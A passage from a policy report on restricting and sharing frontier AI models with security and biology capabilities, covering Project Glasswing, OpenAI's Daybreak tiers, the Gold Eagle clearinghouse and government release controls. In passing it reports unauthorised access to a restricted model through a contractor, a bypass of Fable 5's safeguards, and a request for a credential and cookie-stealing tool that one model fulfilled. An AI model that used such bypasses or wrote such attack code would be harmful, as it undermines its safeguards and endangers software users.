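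Moonshot also set the release date for the weights in advance, and it had no public agreement with the British and American testers to postpone the release if the results were bad.

Under Anthropic's November pause, by contrast, the models stay closed to the general public until the filters improve, which puts the burden on the company to show that a release is safe enough. But "better filters" is a vague condition. A more useful one might specify how much expert effort it should take to get past the filters and how many harmless requests they may block. Without a published standard, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Anthropic ended the pause because the filters had become good enough or because a competitor had released a better model.

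## Sharing with vetted defenders and researchers

A developer that keeps a model from the public can still share it with people who would use it to prevent harm. For example, a software company could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own products before criminals get access to similar models. In their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues called such an arrangement a sharing regime. They suggested that trusted organisations might share AI research on hacking with each other to find flaws, even if publishing it would be harmful.

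The organisers of a sharing scheme have to decide what to share, such as a model, its results or only a warning about one flaw. They also need membership criteria and someone to apply them. Members usually have obligations in return, such as keeping the material secure, accepting inspections or reporting what they find. The organisers also need a plan for making the material public, because a secret flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it, and users have to know about the fix to install it.

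### Information-sharing centres

Brundage and colleagues took their model for sharing from the security industry, where companies exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Most serve one sector, such as banking, electricity or water. A company that detects an attack tells its centre, and the centre warns the other members, often without naming the victim. In 1998, the US government began encouraging industries to set up such centres.

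Many centres label each message to show how widely recipients may share it. Red restricts it to the people who received it, amber to their organisation and its clients, and green to the wider security community. Anyone may share a message marked "clear", such as WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), in which the American water industry's centre relayed a public announcement. The system depends on trust because members can ignore the labels.

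Companies may also hesitate to report a weakness if customers could sue them or regulators could punish them for it. Congress tried to remove this fear with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the act protects companies from liability when they share information about threats and defences, and protects competitors from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

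It is hard to say how well sharing has worked, because nobody can count the attacks that warnings prevented. Official audits such as Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury’s Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) look at how agencies carry out the act rather than how well sharing works. One federal programme for exchanging technical warnings automatically shows that a voluntary network can depend heavily on a few members. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of warnings it carried fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one agency stopped contributing.

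The closest equivalent among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models and safeguards, attempts to misuse or break into their systems, and dangerous capabilities. This could be useful because a trick that gets past one company's safeguards may work on another's. But members share the information confidentially, so outsiders can't tell how often they warn each other or whether anyone acts on the warnings. All six companies were American, so the agreement didn't include the Chinese developers of many leading open-weight models.

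A member of an ISAC can do little damage with a warning about a recent attack, but someone who misuses a model that can find and exploit new flaws can do much more. A developer that shares such a model therefore has to choose recipients more carefully and keep monitoring them.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a plan for selected organisations to use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The launch partners were the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that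 build or maintain critical software got access.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for security work. Its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any computer running it just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

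Mythos Preview was even further ahead of its predecessors at turning flaws into attacks. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes the results of an Anthropic test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Willison also found the OpenBSD fix in the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

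Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners were to share information and good practices with each other "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic couldn't describe most of the flaws publicly, since attackers could have used the details. For many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that the two match, which shows that Anthropic knew about the flaw in April. It normally publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner.

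### Unauthorised access on the first day

A group on Discord told Bloomberg that it had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day of the model's announcement (Tech Brew, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model by using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company.

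The group reportedly used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks, and still had access about two weeks later, when Bloomberg published the story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. It then revoked the group's access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from Cal-CSIC, California's cybersecurity centre.

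Anthropic could shut the group out because it hosted the model. But people with worse intentions could have used the same two weeks to prepare attacks. The group also got in through a supplier, so better vetting of the partner organisations wouldn't have kept them out. As Tech Brew noted in its headline, the group had the model before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps defend critical infrastructure.

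### From discovery to repair

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May, the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired.

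It gave much more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Found by Mythos Preview, using its own ratings | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and still rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
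| Patched | 75 |

The researchers, mostly from six outside firms, rejected about 9% of the findings they checked and lowered the severity of many others. This saved maintainers from spending time on those false alarms. Some maintainers preferred to receive reports before they were checked, so the 530 includes flaws that only Claude had rated. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told members of an open-source security mailing list that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches.

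Most of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took an average of two weeks to patch, so maintainers had not necessarily ignored the flaws that remained unpatched. Anthropic also thought it had missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. But it acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

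Good AI-written security reports had begun to reach open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, as saying that such reports went from obvious nonsense to real findings within about a month. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on them.

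Companies that could repair their own code moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The contrast suggests that by May, people to check and repair code were in shorter supply than models to find flaws in it.

To help open-source maintainers, Anthropic formed a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that assists them with incoming reports. In August it announced a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The credits could pay for an AI system to draft patches, but not for volunteers to take time off work to review them.

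### Which organisations joined

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They were based in more than 15 countries and included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors the first group had barely covered. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also joined.

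Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce access, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. A town's water company would not qualify by that standard, but it would benefit if the makers of its control systems qualified. The company would still have to use weaker tools to find flaws in any software of its own.

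After the expansion Glasswing had about 200 members, but most countries still had none. Anthropic said it intended to reach many more places, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, which left little time to vet so many applicants.

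In August Anthropic began sharing Mythos 5's results more widely than the model itself. Claude Security's business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code, and security companies could build it into their products. A hospital using such a product might receive a list of suggested patches but have no way to ask the model for an attack. Someone who only receives patches is less dangerous than someone who can direct the model, so Anthropic can offer patches to customers it hasn't vetted as thoroughly. This approach works less well for security researchers, who often need to explore a problem in ways that a product's designer didn't foresee.

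### Verified access for security professionals

OpenAI's security programme, now called Daybreak, was open to more people than Anthropic's from the start. When OpenAI added new access levels in April 2026, both individuals and organisations could apply, while Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic expanded its own Cyber Verification Program on 6 October and moved Glasswing's members into its top tier, and the two companies' programmes have since become more alike.

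| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work, though not on the most capable models | Identity check, and a physical security key for individuals |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Models trained for security work, and fewer refusals on the most capable general models | Separate approval and stronger verification |
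| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software and checking reported flaws | Identity check and basic account security |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Proof of professional work, background checks and at most 75 users |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | High-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Review with the US government and at most 25 users |

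A "red team", which attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, needs help that a criminal would also want. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the example of a request for a Mac program that bypasses password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol and the version available through Daybreak Blue both refused, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for Daybreak Red customers, complied.

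OpenAI measured the difference on a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the Blue version 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue switches off the filters around the model but leaves its trained refusals in place. Training improved GPT-5.6-Cyber at some specialised tasks, but it scored lower than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing reports, probably because some of its reports were too short. For these requests, Red customers mainly gain fewer refusals, so OpenAI relies much more on vetting and monitoring those customers.

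Vetting can confirm who an applicant is and whether they do security work, but not what they will do next. Attackers also steal honest customers' accounts, so OpenAI and Anthropic have added account security rules. OpenAI's individual customers must sign in with a physical security key, and Anthropic's must replace the codes that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days. Anthropic also keeps records of what members of its *Cyber Verification Program* ask and receive, with exceptions for some organisations, and may reduce or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies.

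The entry requirements are easier for established firms to meet. A firm that tests other organisations' security can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates and provide evidence of recent work. These are reasonable ways to exclude criminals posing as a security firm, but they also exclude talented newcomers. Individuals can't apply for the higher tiers at either AI company, although some of the best flaw-finders work alone.

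Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer. Hugging Face's security team needed help within hours. Organisations that might be attacked would therefore have to apply beforehand, and many won't think to do so until they need access.

### Access for life scientists

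Sharing serves a different purpose in biology than in software security. A software company with early access to a model can find and fix flaws before attackers discover them. Most biologists who want access are trying to develop medicines or understand disease, and their work won't usually protect anyone from a weapon made with the same model. Vetted access mainly lets them do legitimate research that the filters on public models would block.

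OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, on 16 April 2026. At first only business customers in the United States could apply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three conditions: an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have procedures to prevent misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure system. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Eligible organisations in other countries have been able to join since 11 September.

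OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate programme that lets vetted organisations use the company's general models for biology. Applicants have to explain who they are and what they plan to do. These conditions suit a drug company with a compliance department better than a small laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that buying a subscription doesn't give anyone access to the specialised model.

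It is hard to tell how much excluded scientists lose. GPT-Rosalind outperformed OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on six of 11 tasks in one set of research tests. On a harder problem, predicting what unpublished RNA sequences do, GPT-Rosalind's best of ten attempts beat 95% of human experts' past scores. The specialised model seems to give its users a real advantage at some tasks and little or none at others.

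Anthropic was further behind in August, when it said that its Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, and that researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to its weaker Opus models for now. It was working with the US government on a programme that would let life scientists use Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. In September the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) described this programme as invite-only. An invite-only programme gives scientists no way to prepare an application or challenge an unfair rule, which public criteria would allow even if they were strict.

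The scheme for sharing the Microsoft team's protein data is narrower than model access, because approved researchers get specific files instead of a model that can answer new questions. Its reviewers can judge in advance what the files contain, while a company that vets biologists for model access has to judge what they might request months later.

### Gold Eagle

AI models have produced so many reports of software flaws that the US government is trying to coordinate the reports. On 14 July 2026 the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run with industry. President Trump had ordered its creation on 2 June. AI developers and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

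Gold Eagle shares information about flaws rather than access to models. Reports enter through VINCE, an existing system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, home of the CERT Coordination Center. Software helps check that each flaw is real, combine duplicate reports and identify the most dangerous flaws. CERT can then notify the makers of the affected products, and the government can pass fixes on to the organisations that need them. If ten companies scan the same open-source program and find the same flaw, its maintainer might get one checked report instead of ten.

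The clearinghouse could be especially useful to people outside programmes such as Glasswing. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that better sharing could help local governments and other small operators that can't look for flaws themselves (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) still found the programme's value unclear. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, said CERT didn't have enough funding for the analysts that such a large programme needs. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. Most researchers will also continue to report flaws to the software's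 maker first, so Gold Eagle may receive only a small fraction of them.

A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target, because anyone who broke into it could learn about weaknesses in many products without hacking each maker. The Discord group's access to Mythos Preview shows that the store's operators would need to guard against their suppliers' mistakes as well as their own.

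Companies also have reasons not to report flaws. Shane Barney, a former government security official, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little information about how the government would protect companies that did. The 2015 act might cover them, but Wiley Rein advised participants to ask their lawyers whether it applied and what would happen if it expired.

Other critics questioned whether the country needed Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security company Corridor, argued that private companies were already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security company Chainguard have set up their own projects to coordinate work on flaws. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, whose company therefore runs an alternative to Gold Eagle, still saw a useful role for the government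 in telling people about flaws and what to do about them. That role is Gold Eagle's best chance of success, since the government knows which systems hostile states are trying to attack and can say which repairs are urgent.

The security company Mandiant reported in March that patches were appearing an average of seven days after attackers began exploiting the flaws. A clearinghouse can shorten this delay only if it sends reports to software makers faster than researchers would directly. Moussouris recommended recording current repair times so that people could later tell whether Gold Eagle had helped.

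### Commercial advantage

Access to a restricted model can be valuable to a business as well as useful for defence. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, three of Glasswing's launch partners, sell security products and could use the model months before most of their competitors. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI let the same three companies, along with Accenture and IBM, build its security models into products and services.

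Choosing such companies makes sense for security, because their products protect many customers and a flaw could expose all of them. None of this proves that membership has won them business. But a smaller competitor without access has to convince customers that its product is just as good, and the companies deciding who gets access also profit from the members' use of their models.

The AI developers gain publicity too. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and says it had "elements of a publicity stunt", though it adds that the caution may have been justified. Willison also thought calling a model too dangerous to release was a good way to attract attention. But he considered the risk credible and the extra time for defenders a fair trade-off.

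An independent organisation could choose members without having a product to sell. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might be the best place to run large security projects in the medium term. In October, Anthropic was still deciding on applications itself, with the US government involved in the top tier. Publishing its criteria was better than choosing partners privately, since rejected applicants can at least see which requirements they didn't meet.

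### What outsiders could do with weaker models

Restricting the best model protects people only to the extent that attackers can't do the same work with another model. Anthropic said in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and the publicly available Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. This suggests a larger difference in practice, though some of the increase could have come from a more thorough search.

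The difference was greatest in turning Firefox flaws into working attacks, which Mythos Preview did 181 times and Opus 4.6 did twice. Defenders can often repair a flaw without writing an attack, so those outside Glasswing could still do much useful work with public models. Criminals need working attacks, and those limited to public models lacked Mythos Preview's ability to write them. Excluded defenders were still at a disadvantage, because a working attack helps show which of many flaws to fix first.

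## Government control over releases

In the cases so far, developers mostly decided for themselves who could use a model. In 2026, the US government began to take part in these decisions, sometimes against the developer's wishes.

Governments can influence a release by requiring developers to publish reports on a model's dangers or send them to a regulator, which leaves the decision to release with the developer. They can also test the model before it comes out, or choose its first customers. Export controls are stricter, because they can forbid a developer to share a model with foreigners without a licence. A government can also refuse to buy a model, or to hire contractors that use it. In June 2026 American officials used testing, customer approval and export controls on models from Anthropic and OpenAI within four weeks.

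### The June order on voluntary testing

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse and gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

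Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that would get the model early.

The order's text places the 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. Those partners may then have the model to themselves for a period that the order does not limit. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a rejected May draft had allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

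The order states that nothing in its section on new models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that clause didn't remove powers the government already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive to stop every foreign national from using either model, whether abroad or in the United States. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

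The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known time the US had used export controls in this way. The research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

The letter cited national security but gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that they had described the evidence only verbally. This was the Amazon researchers' bypass, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said other public models could also do this.

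Anthropic obeyed but argued that a narrow bypass was a poor reason to recall a product. No developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The company did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Many security specialists agreed that the evidence was thin. Alex Stamos of Corridor said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Officials may have had other evidence, but they gave outsiders no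 way to judge it.

A ban on foreigners was also a strange response to a fault in the safeguards. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and most of the foreigners who lost access had done nothing wrong. Officials used export law, which exists to keep technology from other countries, for something closer to a product recall.

Some critics suspected retaliation because the administration already had a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after Anthropic raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. But officials soon restricted a model from OpenAI too, which suggests Anthropic's politics were not their only concern. They had been worried about AI hacking since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and even David Sacks, who opposed heavy restrictions, said there was "some truth" to the warnings about that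 model.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 publicly in late June. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to start with a small group of approved partners instead. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

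OpenAI complied on 26 June. It offered its strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two smaller ones to roughly 20 customers, whom it didn't name. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. ABC News reported that the administration had approved them. OpenAI's wording left it unclear whether the company had only told officials who the customers were or had also given officials a veto, which would be a much greater restriction.

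In OpenAI's own tests, Sol did not reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. It found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox and some building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI admitted that tests couldn't cover every way people might combine the model with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. But it objected to permanent government control of access, which it said would keep the best tools from ordinary users, security teams and partners abroad.

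Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 access for a small group of American security teams and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government had therefore allowed the version with fewer safeguards to return before the version designed for the public. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known customers more than they trusted filters.

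Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who could use the newest models. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

### How the restrictions ended

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, with no remaining ban on foreigners.

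During the 18 days of controls, Anthropic trained the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier alone doesn't explain why the government changed its mind. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what Anthropic did about access by foreign nationals, which was what the directive had forbidden.

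Anthropic also promised to give designated officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share reports on misuse before publishing them, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce kept its power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

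OpenAI got permission for a wide release of GPT-5.6 around 8 July, after CAISI ran more tests. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the company had sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that developers can no longer treat government requests as voluntary. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose two products. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases and companies decide their timing and scope. But Lutnick had publicly said his office worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Conner's description fits the June events better than the official's, although two cases don't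 show that every later request carried the same threat.

Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict such models, with published reasons and a right to go to court. Anthropic's request for a statutory process is close to this, so the two sides disagree less about the power itself than about who can check its use.

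### The unpublished framework and the trusted partner list

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it. People briefed on White House meetings told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). During the 30-day review, which would involve several agencies, officials would store a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could access it and log everyone who did.

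Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so testers would examine something close to what customers get. But such a review comes too late to catch problems during development. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved an internal research model, and a review of finished products might never have covered it.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's review of GPT-6 Astra a "productive process" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical", its highest danger rating, for hacking. OpenAI released it first to selected organisations in the Daybreak programme, with a wider release to follow within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). A review can therefore end in a public release even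 for a model with this rating, though OpenAI kept the strongest hacking functions for trusted testers.

It is still unclear who the government's trusted partners are. In July, a person familiar with the plans said the White House would approve partners through Gold Eagle, taking the choice away from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The official who spoke to CNBC denied that the government controlled releases. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know the list or the thresholds for covered models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies competing for a place on the list without knowing how the programme works.

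Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the classified tests could help developers train models to pass them, and attackers could use a list of partners to choose targets. But officials could publish the rules for joining without revealing the tests or the partners. Conner points out that under secret rules, an administration could give a new model to one political party before an election and withhold it from the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nobody outside the programme could easily find out. Fortune notes that smaller developers also fear that rules written with a few large companies will favour closed models.

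CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Around the same time, people in the industry told Axios that they still didn't know who would review the models or how to contact the government about a model (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

Even close allies may not get early access to new models. The White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI in September to withhold new models from British government testers until American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Such a delay could give American defenders a head start, but it also excludes a second group of experts who might find problems the first group missed.

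### What the European Union requires

The European Union sets legal duties for developers but does not require them to get formal approval before a release. Under its AI Act, makers of general-purpose models have had to meet basic requirements since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

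The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

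A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show they meet these duties. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. They also agree to define unacceptable risk in advance and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

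For each such model, signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report covering the risk assessment and the reasons for release. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on sale, but developers can sometimes send the full version up to 15 working days later. Officials may therefore have little time to read it before the release. The public may see only a summary, which signatories must publish when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

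Open models get a partial exemption. If the weights are public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, the developer doesn't have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other businesses. The copyright policy and the training data summary are still required. A model with systemic risk gets no exemption, so the largest open-weight models have the same safety duties as closed ones.

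In its guidelines, the Commission also excludes models whose licences forbid commercial use, limit the number of users or require separate commercial agreements for some uses. Kimi K3's $20 million revenue condition would probably be enough to disqualify it. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has an MIT licence and could qualify if it posed no systemic risk.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also conduct its own evaluation of a model and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A recall could take a hosted model offline within hours, but it couldn't remove copies of open weights that people had already downloaded.

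### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

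Such a company must publish a report by the day it releases a new model. The report summarises the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The company may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or warn the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million for each violation.

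The law also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, which are easy to miss in a review of finished products. Large developers regularly send summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state, but they don't have to publish the summaries.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, but both laws can influence releases, because a company that publishes a misleading assessment risks a penalty and gives critics specific claims to check.

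Congress could override parts of these laws. A bipartisan draft released in June 2026 would have created federal rules for AI and temporarily suspended certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### American policy on open weights

Despite these interventions against closed models, American officials have been reluctant to restrict open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the models' capabilities and risks, decide what evidence would justify action, and be ready to act if that evidence appeared.

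In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that placed export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but not on published weights. In May, before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models because they help small businesses and researchers and could spread American technology abroad. The plan left the choice between an open and a closed release to the developer.

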